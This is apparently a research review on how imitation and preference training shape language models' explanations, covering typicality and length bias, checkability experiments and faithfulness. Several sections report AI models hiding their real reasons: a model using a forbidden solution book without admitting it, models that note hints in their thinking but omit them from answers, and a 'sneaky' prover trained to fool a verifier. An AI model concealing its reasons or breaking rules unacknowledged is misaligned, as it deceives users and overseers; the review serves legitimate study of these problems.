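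A model that imitates people also learns from their shortcuts. When the researchers checked 1,000 of the workers' explanations, they found an error rate of 9.6% overall and nearly 20% for pairs in which the first sentence implied the second. They attributed this partly to workers having an incentive to write less, which often led them to give only one of the points the explanation needed.

*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) argues that careless work does not fully explain the problem. In one *e-SNLI* example, a worker had to explain why the statement that men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival implies that men are attending a festival. The worker wrote, "The men are attending the festival," which is true but only repeats the conclusion. In another, the worker had to explain why "Several bikers on a stone road, with spectators watching" implies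 that the bikers are on a stone road. The label is correct, but the worker argued that the spectators mean there must be a bike competition, which is irrelevant to whether the bikers are on a stone road.

Tan gives two reasons why even careful people may fail to provide valid explanations. First, explaining takes more understanding than predicting. Most drivers know that turning the key will start the car, for example, but few could say how. Second, people have limited access to their own reasoning. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences that were based on race. A model trained on such justifications would learn to give legitimate-sounding reasons instead of the real ones. Every ordinary explanation is also incomplete, because nobody starts from axioms and sets out each step. Tan still thinks incomplete explanations can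 be useful if researchers identify what is missing before treating them as the correct answer.

Much of today's imitation data comes from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish the training data. One version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models. A model trained this way picks up human habits indirectly, along with any effects of the training those other models received.

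### Learning from people's choices

Preference training starts with pairs. A rater might see two letters to the bank's refused applicant, one that mentions her car and one that doesn't, and choose the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and fit a reward model, which gives every text a score *r*. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Long Way to Go*:

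Pr(rater prefers A to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two letters' scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that each letter will win half the time. If A scores one point higher, it should win 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead it should win 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The data record which letter won but not why. If raters pass over the letter that mentions the car because a car's age sounds like an odd reason, the reward model learns to give odd reasons lower scores.

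The developers then adjust the language model to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A reward model is reliable only for texts somewhat like those it was trained on, so without the KL penalty, the tuned model could learn to produce strange texts that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the starting model.

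This trade-off has an exact solution. If π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of writing text *y*, the best tuned model gives it the probability

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write the objective for any tuned model π as the average of *r* − β log(π/π₀). Substituting the formula for π\* turns this into β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π\*. Real training only approximates this solution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, aims at the same target but learns from the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

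### Why familiar wording wins

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may say each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces some of this repetition to the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters choose the more typical of two equally good answers slightly more often. The paper calls this preference typicality bias, and training amplifies it.

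Their measure of typicality is the probability that a base model gives a text, since base models learn from huge amounts of ordinary writing. They assume that the learned reward is

*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α log π₀(*y*)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Here *r*_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution above, and using the fact that e^((α/β) log π₀) is just π₀ raised to the power α/β, gives

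π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × e^(*r*_true(*y*)/β)

So the tuned model raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α is positive, that power is more than 1, and texts that were already likely become more likely while the rest become less likely.

Suppose a base model can give two equally good explanations for a loan refusal, a familiar one with probability 0.6 and an unusual one with probability 0.4. If α/β = 2, training cubes these probabilities, to 0.216 and 0.064, and rescales them to sum to 1. The familiar explanation's probability rises to about 0.77, and the unusual one's falls to about 0.23.

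| α/β | Power | Familiar explanation | Unusual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

If the unusual explanation is better, it can still catch up, but at α/β = 2 it needs three times the quality advantage it would need without the bias.

To look for the bias in real data, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. Across all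 28,283 pairs, with an adjustment for correctness, the estimates of α were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader check on four preference datasets, in which five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 52% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because preferred answers may simply be better, and because GPT-4, not people, made the choices in one dataset.

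The HelpSteer result has a similar weakness. Two answers can be equally correct while one is better organised, which may make it both more helpful and easier to predict. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had trouble separating typicality from quality when they tried to make pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. They read eight of the pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. But three of the less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, compared with one of the more predictable stories. Some of what looks like typicality bias could therefore be good judgment.

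The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text, while the researchers estimated α from the average per token (a word or piece of a word). For texts of *n* tokens, the power would be 1 + α/(*n*β). Singhal and colleagues used a β of 0.04. With that value and an α of 0.57, the power for a 100-token explanation is about 1.14, which would raise the familiar explanation's probability only from 0.60 to 0.61. Treating the same α as a whole-text figure would give a power of about 15 and raise the probability above 0.99. Reward scales differ between systems, so neither result is a forecast. The data support a bias towards typical text, but they don't show that it is strong enough to cause most of the sameness in chatbot answers.

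### Other sources of sameness

Several 2026 studies suggest that much of the narrowing has other causes. Karouzos and colleagues had different versions of Olmo 3 answer each prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Each figure is a version's variety as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Change after imitation | Change after DPO | Change after final reinforcement learning | Variety left |
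|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from two models' reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Then retrained on broader data | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In both versions, the largest loss of variety came from imitation, before any preference training. Versions that skipped imitation and DPO kept 93% of their variety. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm.

Imitation doesn't have to narrow a model's range of answers, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared four models with people who had answered large social surveys. In three of the models, two answers to the same question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. After enough fine-tuning on people's real responses, all four models came close to the human rate. More data would not similarly remove typicality bias, because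 a larger sample of raters' choices would only give a more precise measure of their taste.

Preference training can also make explanations less varied even when raters don't prefer typical ones. In the exact solution, a gap in reward between two explanations multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.04, a gap of just 0.1 turns two equally likely explanations into a split of 92% to 8%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) therefore argue, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that lost variety is often a result of the objective itself, not a fault in the training. They add that when two texts earn exactly the same reward, training doesn't change their relative odds, as in the first row of the loan example, where 0.6 and 0.4 stay as they were. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)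 attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward itself.

Narrower output is therefore not evidence of typicality bias. A better test is whether preference training makes writing more predictable, and the results are mixed. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small models through training and measured how predictable their stories were to a model from the other family. Surprisal per token, which is lower for more predictable text, fell by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other. Nearly all of that drop came during imitation, and preference training with DPO reversed a little of it. The stories did become more predictable to each family's own trained model after DPO, so preference training may have strengthened the family's own style more than it moved the writing towards ordinary prose.

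The same study tested whether training also makes models favor predictable writing when they act as judges. Developers increasingly use models in place of human raters, and a biased judge could reinforce the bias of the next model. When the judges chose the better of two stories, training did not increase any judge's preference for the predictable one by as much as one percentage point, although the data can't rule out an increase of about five points on the most unequal pairs.

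A narrowed model may also be worse at giving a different kind of explanation on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side almost every time, and with further training they got worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to. The decline was greater when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weaker. Usually the models could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction. The experiment didn't involve typical and unusual reasons, but it suggests that asking for a less obvious reason may not undo one-sided training. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful, having found that asking models for five responses with a probability for each made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.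 However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked no better than asking for all the answers.

### Why answers get longer

Typicality is only one influence on a rater's choice. Singhal and colleagues found that length explained much of what early preference training achieved. They trained models on three sets of preferences and compared the answers from before and after training. They also ran the same training with a crude substitute for the reward model that rewarded an answer only for getting close to a longer target length.

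| Source of preferences | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain not explained by length | Wins against starting model, learned reward | Wins, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of long answers | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Votes on a technical forum | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Automatically generated conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length reward didn't measure quality, yet it did about as well as the learned one. Language models judged the comparisons and may also have favoured long answers, so the win rates don't show that people would have agreed.

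Raters had only a slight preference for longer answers. The reward models' scores favoured length much more strongly, with a correlation of 0.72 between score and length on the human-rated answers. Balancing the training data removed the correlation, but the reward model then matched people's choices only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding a length penalty made training fail on two of the three datasets. On the third, it cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers lost to the longer ones more often than they won.

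People don't always choose the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) draws on a collection of 140,000 human choices to build a test set of cases in which people picked one answer over another that was at least 30% longer and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that had only learned "longer is better" would get every case wrong.

Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction, penalising long answers even when the shorter alternative is wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer and a correct answer to a maths problem. The correct answer was either concise or padded to more than twice the length. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had worked to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded.

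Penalising length can also have unintended effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token. Answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and scores on a multiple-choice test held steady. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A likely reason is that doubts and qualifications take up words, so a length penalty trains the model to leave them out. Reward models already favour leaving them out. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, all five reward models also became less likely to choose those answers.

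Developers could easily miss this kind of side effect. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of a reward model on a fixed set of texts can show whether a correction has removed a bias or pushed the model towards a different one. To find out, developers have to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select among a model's answers, and then measure what else changed. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to tell which had happened.

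### Familiar but not brief

Whether a preference for typical text also favours short text depends on how raters perceive typicality. Every added word lowers the probability of a whole text, so raters who responded to total probability would nearly always favour short explanations. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a simulated rater of this kind, which would choose a short text over a long one about 97% of the time even though its own distribution favoured long ones. Real raters don't behave like that. If they respond to how familiar the wording is on average, which is what the HelpSteer estimate measures, stock phrases can make a text more appealing.

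Suppose an explanation has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, and a model adds 20 tokens of boilerplate averaging −1, such as "Lenders consider many factors when they review an application." The average rises to −2. With α at 0.57, the padded version gains 0.57 points of reward and should beat the original 64% of the time, even though it explains nothing more. Any preference for length itself would add to that advantage. Preference training may therefore produce explanations that are typical but long. The bank's applicant, for example, could get three paragraphs about debt and responsible lending that never mention her car. If developers correct for length, they may instead get short explanations that sound too sure.

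### Putting the affirmative first

None of these studies trained a model for affirmation-first ordering, alone or together with typicality and brevity. Such work may exist under another name, but these studies don't show what effects the combination would have. The closest is an instruction to the *e-SNLI* workers that recommended "Anyone can knit, not just women" over "It cannot be inferred they are women." The recommended explanation puts the affirmative first, but Camburu and colleagues chose it because it makes sense on its own, and they never tested the order.

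A developer could train for the order directly by writing each explanation twice, with the same claims in both orders, and rewarding the version that starts with the affirmative ones. Because the two versions would be equally long and make the same points, the reward model could learn little except the order. But the language model would then write its own explanations, and the easiest way to avoid putting negative claims first is to leave them out. A length penalty would also encourage it to omit them. A model trained for all three habits at once could learn to give two familiar reasons for its answer and leave out the evidence against it.

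## Do human-like explanations make answers easier to check?

The main argument for human-like explanations is that a few familiar reasons in plain words could make an AI system's answers easy enough to check that people would do it. People who oversee the system can catch its mistakes only if they check its answers, and they will do so only if it takes no more time and effort than they are willing to spend. A loan officer with 60 applications a day cannot rework each one from the applicant's bank statements. But if the system's explanation is that an applicant missed two payments last year, she can look that up in a minute.

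### When checking is worth the effort

Many early experiments found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong AI answers, and some researchers blamed ingrained biases. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people instead weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits, often without noticing. They can solve the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it with no effort. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

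A simple inequality captures the idea. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, a correct decision is worth *b*, and checking costs *c* and always leads to the correct decision. Accepting the answer earns *pb* on average, while checking earns *b* − *c*. Checking therefore pays when

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *b*

If a correct decision is worth 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort when the AI is right 80% of the time, but only 1 cent when it is right 98% of the time. So the more reliable a system is, the less effort checking must take for anyone to bother.

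Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

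In the first experiment, the path reduced overreliance when the mazes were 50 × 50 squares but made no clear difference when they were 10 × 10 or 25 × 25. Checking whether a path crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a large maze, but only a little less than solving a small one.

The second experiment gave people the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the path drawn on the maze, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. This is a concern for language models, whose explanations are usually text. Even a complete and accurate description may not help if the reader has to work to match it to the problem.

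A third, exploratory experiment made the errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. This suggests that people reject errors they can see, but the group was small, and a real system that could detect its own illegal move could look for another route.

The last two experiments looked at benefits. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correctly solved maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. They would also give up part of their pay for an explanation. When the answer alone paid 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

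### What a reader can verify

Mazes are unusually easy to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this is why the explanations worked, and that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They collected 29 results and looked for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The explanation allowed verification in five of the results, and the team did better than either member alone in all five. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known.

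Their numerical example shows how valuable verification can be. Avery can identify 80% of a set of images, Blake can identify 50%, and an AI system can identify only 10%. Suppose its explanations let both people recognise every correct answer, and they solve the other cases themselves. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and a person alone is right in a share *h*, the team is right in

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

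of them. That gives Avery 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake 55%. Even a poor system helps if people can tell when it is right. With a system that is right 80% of the time, Blake would reach 90%.

Few real tasks allow this. A maze resembles the problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, where finding a solution can take an enormous search but confirming one is quick. Even in a maze, a path that goes through a wall proves only that the explanation is wrong, since another path might lead to the same exit. Fok and Weld also imagine asking which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They predict that showing the path to the chosen exit would help little, because the reader would still have to find paths to the other two. Showing the shortest path to all three would help. An explanation that gives only the case for its own answer would leave out the other two paths, which the reader needs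 for comparison.

Highlighting the supporting text can make some answers easy to check, but not others. A reader can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from one highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show that the whole review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

The loan officer's case falls in between, because she can confirm that the applicant missed two payments, but nobody can confirm in advance that the applicant will fail to repay. Familiar, concrete reasons make the facts easy to check, and she may then feel that she has checked the prediction too. Verification also depends on what the reader knows. Someone who doesn't know that a path through a maze may not cross walls can't verify a solution by looking at it. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether the reader can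 verify the answer matters more than whether the explanation reports how the model found it.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down?

Two related studies measured how the wording of an explanation affects the time people need to use it. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The explanations were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. For example, an alien is coughing at the weekend, the system recommends fruit and grains, and the participant has to say whether the recommendation follows from the rules. The researchers could write the relevant rule in two ways:

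- **With a defined concept:** If checking the news or coughing, then windy. If weekend and windy, then fruit and grains.
- **Spelled out:** If weekend and (checking the news or coughing), then fruit and grains.

They also varied the number of rules, the number of items each rule recommended and how often the same condition appeared. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly.

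| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues: food / medicine | Lage and colleagues: food / medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more recommended item per rule | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of defined | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |

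New concepts slowed people down the most. Repeating a condition slowed them only a little, and in the second study the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected definitions to help, but people were faster with fewer, longer rules than with more, simpler ones. This may be because readers had to look at a second line to find each definition, or because the definitions were arbitrary ("windy" does not normally mean coughing). A familiar term used in its usual sense, such as "missed payment", would presumably slow readers less. If so, typical wording could speed up checking in a way that shortening the text would not.

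Accuracy changed much less than time. In the first study it tended to fall as explanations got longer, and may have risen slightly with more new concepts, perhaps because these made people concentrate. In the second study no change to the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Complexity could still do harm outside these studies. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and removed those who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long over a single question, leaving 452 of 600 people in the first study and 367 of 900 in the second. A busy overseer might skip checking if it took an extra 20 seconds per answer.

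Participants were generally more satisfied with explanations that let them answer quickly. That seems to support training on people's ratings, but Lage and colleagues point out that participants also earned a higher hourly wage when they answered faster.

They also asked people to predict the system's recommendation, and to say whether a change in the alien's situation would affect whether the recommendation suited it. People generally took longest on the questions about changes, and got more of them wrong than when they predicted a recommendation. A refused loan applicant faces the same kind of question when she wonders whether clearing her debts would change the decision. None of these tasks required people to judge whether the rules themselves were good. Someone could correctly confirm that a refusal follows from the bank's rules without noticing that the rules are unfair or inaccurate.

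### When an explanation makes people worse

An explanation can also teach people how to judge later cases for themselves. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested this with a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players took turns claiming nine territories across three islands, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The disguise was necessary because adults in earlier trials already played ordinary noughts and crosses too well to improve much.

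A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these rules into text and pictures. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine examples and then chose moves in 15 more positions. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, but only half saw explanations. The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

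| Type of position | What the rule told players to do | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the winning move. | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Create two threats at once while leaving the opponent none. | Better than learning from examples alone |
| Win in three moves | Create one threat, let the opponent block it, then reach a position that wins in two. | Worse |

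The researchers explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". To fall within it, an explanation must be simple enough to learn and take less effort to use than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule saved no effort. The two-move rule let participants count threats instead of searching through the opponent's replies, so the new concept was worth the time it took to learn. The three-move rule had seven parts in full, and participants seemed to remember only some of them, which may be worse than having no rule at all.

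The idea fits the maze results well, but the evidence for the exact limits is weak. The researchers used what participants in the same experiment wrote about their strategies to estimate how many parts people could handle. They put the limit at two for the online group and four for a group of 13 university students, which was too small to show whether explanations helped or harmed the students.

### Training a model against a checker

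If explanations help when people can check them, developers can try to train for checkability directly. Kirchner and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2024, using models from the GPT-4 family and primary-school maths problems. They first showed that ordinary training might not be enough. A model rewarded only for correct final answers solved more problems, but its solutions got longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

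The alternative was a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. The prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Ideally, the helpful solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them all (completeness), and no sneaky prover can make it accept a wrong one (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues aimed only to approximate these conditions.

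Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to tell right from wrong solutions, including those from earlier rounds, and then the prover learns to earn reward from the new verifier. Let *s* be the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for that problem. The reward is:

| Prover's role | Solution | Score above average | Score at or below average |
|---|---|---|---|
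| Helpful | Correct | +*s* | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −*s* | −1 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | +*s* | −1 |
| Sneaky | Correct | −*s* | −1 |

The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses. If the verifier accepts any solution with neat equations, the sneaky prover will learn to write neat equations that contain a mistake, and the next verifier will have to rely on a better signal. In later rounds, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find a convincing error.

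Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. The starting model had learned partly from human-written maths. By the end, the prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as that model's, and more of them were correct. The small verifier had therefore worked as a rough substitute for a human reader. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size worked, but one a tenth of its size made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow.

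But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, which the researchers call the legibility tax. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds, although the researchers warn that this test had design flaws. A flawed pilot test also gave no evidence that people judged solutions more accurately when the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. The method requires knowing the right answers during training, which is easy for school maths but not for medical advice or loan decisions.

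### Removing the legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They put the original method's legibility tax at about 20 percentage points, with 60% of problems solved instead of 80%. In their version, developers first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. The translator loses reward if it changes the solver's answer, and training also discourages it from making a wrong answer highly convincing.

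| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee note that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. They used Llama 2 and Qwen2, small, old models by 2026 standards. The translations looked shorter and better structured, but the study did not test human readers, so we don't know whether people can catch more errors in them. The explanation may also differ from how the solver reached its answer, because a separate model writes it.

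Researchers have done more to measure newer models' explanations than to train them in this way. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* covers about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models, including Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning ranked 11th for usefulness, measured by how often two much weaker models could reach the right answer when given part or all of that reasoning. Across models and tasks, accuracy and usefulness were negatively correlated (−0.39), and adjusting for length barely changed this.

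The abstract also reports that reasoning from the most accurate models ranked lowest. The detailed rankings are more mixed, as Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were both among the four most accurate models and ranked first and third for usefulness. Highly accurate models can therefore produce useful reasoning, but don't always. More useful reasoning also tended to help weak models check maths and logic, though it helped less when the reasoning relied on facts. These results come from weak models reading the reasoning, and people may need different things from it.

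### Short is not the same as checkable

The same rankings show that brevity is a poor substitute for checkability. Magistral Small tied for the second-shortest reasoning but came last for usefulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking came tenth for brevity and first for usefulness. Longer reasoning wasn't always more useful, though. Gemma 3 12B wrote the shortest, averaging 686 tokens, and came seventh for usefulness, ahead of models that wrote more. A very short explanation, such as "The answer is 5," can give the reader nothing to check.

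Emmons and colleagues grade an explanation's coverage separately from its legibility. Coverage is whether a person could get from the task to the final answer without adding any reasoning of their own. A short, fluent explanation can be easy to follow and still have poor coverage.

Suppose a shop sells three boxes of 12 pens at €2 a pen, with 10% off. The right total is €64.80, but a model answers €62. It could explain this in three ways:

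| Explanation | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|
| "With the discount, the pens come to €62." | Work out the whole sum |
| "3 × 12 = 36 pens. 36 × €2 = €72. €72 − €10 = €62." | Notice that the model took off €10 instead of 10% |
| The same sum, with each step repeated in other words and a paragraph about how discounts work | Find the same mistake among the repetitions |

A penalty on length rewards cutting the third explanation down to the second, which saves the reader time and loses nothing. But it also rewards cutting the second down to the first, which removes the only line where the mistake is visible.

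## Do such explanations report the model's real reasons?

The worked sum for the pens lets a reader catch the mistake regardless of how the model reached its answer. But the applicant the bank refused needs her letter to tell her what actually counted against her. Training a model to give the reasons people expect can make misleading letters like hers more common, because people approve of expected reasons whether or not they are the real ones.

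### How a familiar reason displaces the real one

Like human raters, a reward model scores only the text of an explanation, so the score does not depend on what actually produced the answer. This does no harm when the model being trained relied on a familiar factor, because the plausible explanation is also faithful, but when it relied on something unusual, the reward favours a false explanation.

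Suppose the bank's model can give either debts or the car as the reason for a refusal, and 70% of the time it gives the factor that decided the case. Raters find debts a more sensible reason, so that explanation gets one extra point of reward. With a β of 0.5, the exact solution for preference training multiplies the odds of the debt explanation by e², or about 7.4.

| What decided the case | Faithful explanations before training | Faithful explanations after training |
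|---|---|---|
| Debts | 70% | 95% |
| Age of car | 70% | 24% |

If debts decide 80% of refusals, the overall share of faithful explanations rises from 70% to 80%. A developer who checked only the average would see an improvement, even though people who were refused because of their cars now get the real reason about a third as often as before.

This is why Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on separating plausibility from faithfulness. They also advised against scoring explanations by how closely they match what people would write. Human explanations describe how a model should have reasoned, but the model's wrong answers need faithful explanations too.

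In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested whether reward models encourage a model to hide its reasons. They gave a small Llama model algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. The model used them anyway. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the correct solution than with the solution to an unrelated problem, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

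The researchers then had a reward model pick the best of 16 responses to each problem. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model was good at spotting correct answers, which accounts for much of the gain in accuracy. But among correct answers, it gave lower scores to those in which the model admitted using the book.

In a second task, the model was told to avoid stereotypes and then chose "his" or "her" to complete sentences about people in stereotyped jobs, such as a toolmaker. Ferreira and colleagues called an explanation unfaithful if it didn't admit the stereotype's influence, but the model chose the stereotyped pronoun and changed its choice when a neutral word replaced the job. Preference training with one reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%. With another reward model, the share fell slightly,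 to 13.2%, so the harm depends on what the reward model scores highly.

In both tasks the model could break a rule, which gives a stronger reason for concealment than unfamiliarity does. The experiments show that a reward model can favour hiding the real reason, but they don't show how often a preference for typical reasons would have that effect.

Ferreira and colleagues also tried a remedy. They reran each prompt without the forbidden information. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response to say that the information had influenced it, and then the reward model scored the edited response. This cut the figure for the pronoun task from 20.8% to between 10% and 13%, but it helped less with the algebra problems.

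### Hints that models follow but leave out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) is the best-known demonstration of unfaithful self-explanations. Turpin and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is (A). The hints shifted the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning often omitted them and gave other grounds for the new answer.

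Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do somewhat better. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) cites two studies from the same year in which these models disclosed hints more often than other models, though far from always. Disclosure also depends on whether one reads the thinking these models write before answering or the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the two and found a very large gap in three models.

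| Model | Thinking that acknowledged the hint | Answers that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These models stated the relevant fact in their thinking and then left it out of the answer. Preference training may contribute to this if it shapes the answer more than the thinking, but the figures don't establish the cause. Across all the models, hints that applied social pressure were acknowledged less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

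The percentages depend heavily on which judge rates the reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, one automated judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful overall, and another rated 82.6%. On hints that invited the model to agree with the user, the two judges differed by 43 percentage points.

Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it does not necessarily do so, and warns that checking for mentions can also mislead because a model can mention a hint that had no influence. Suppose a professor's opinion prompts a model to look for arguments for option B, and one of those arguments then determines its answer. An explanation that gives only that argument is accurate, but it omits information a reader needs to judge whether the model would have chosen B without the professor's opinion.

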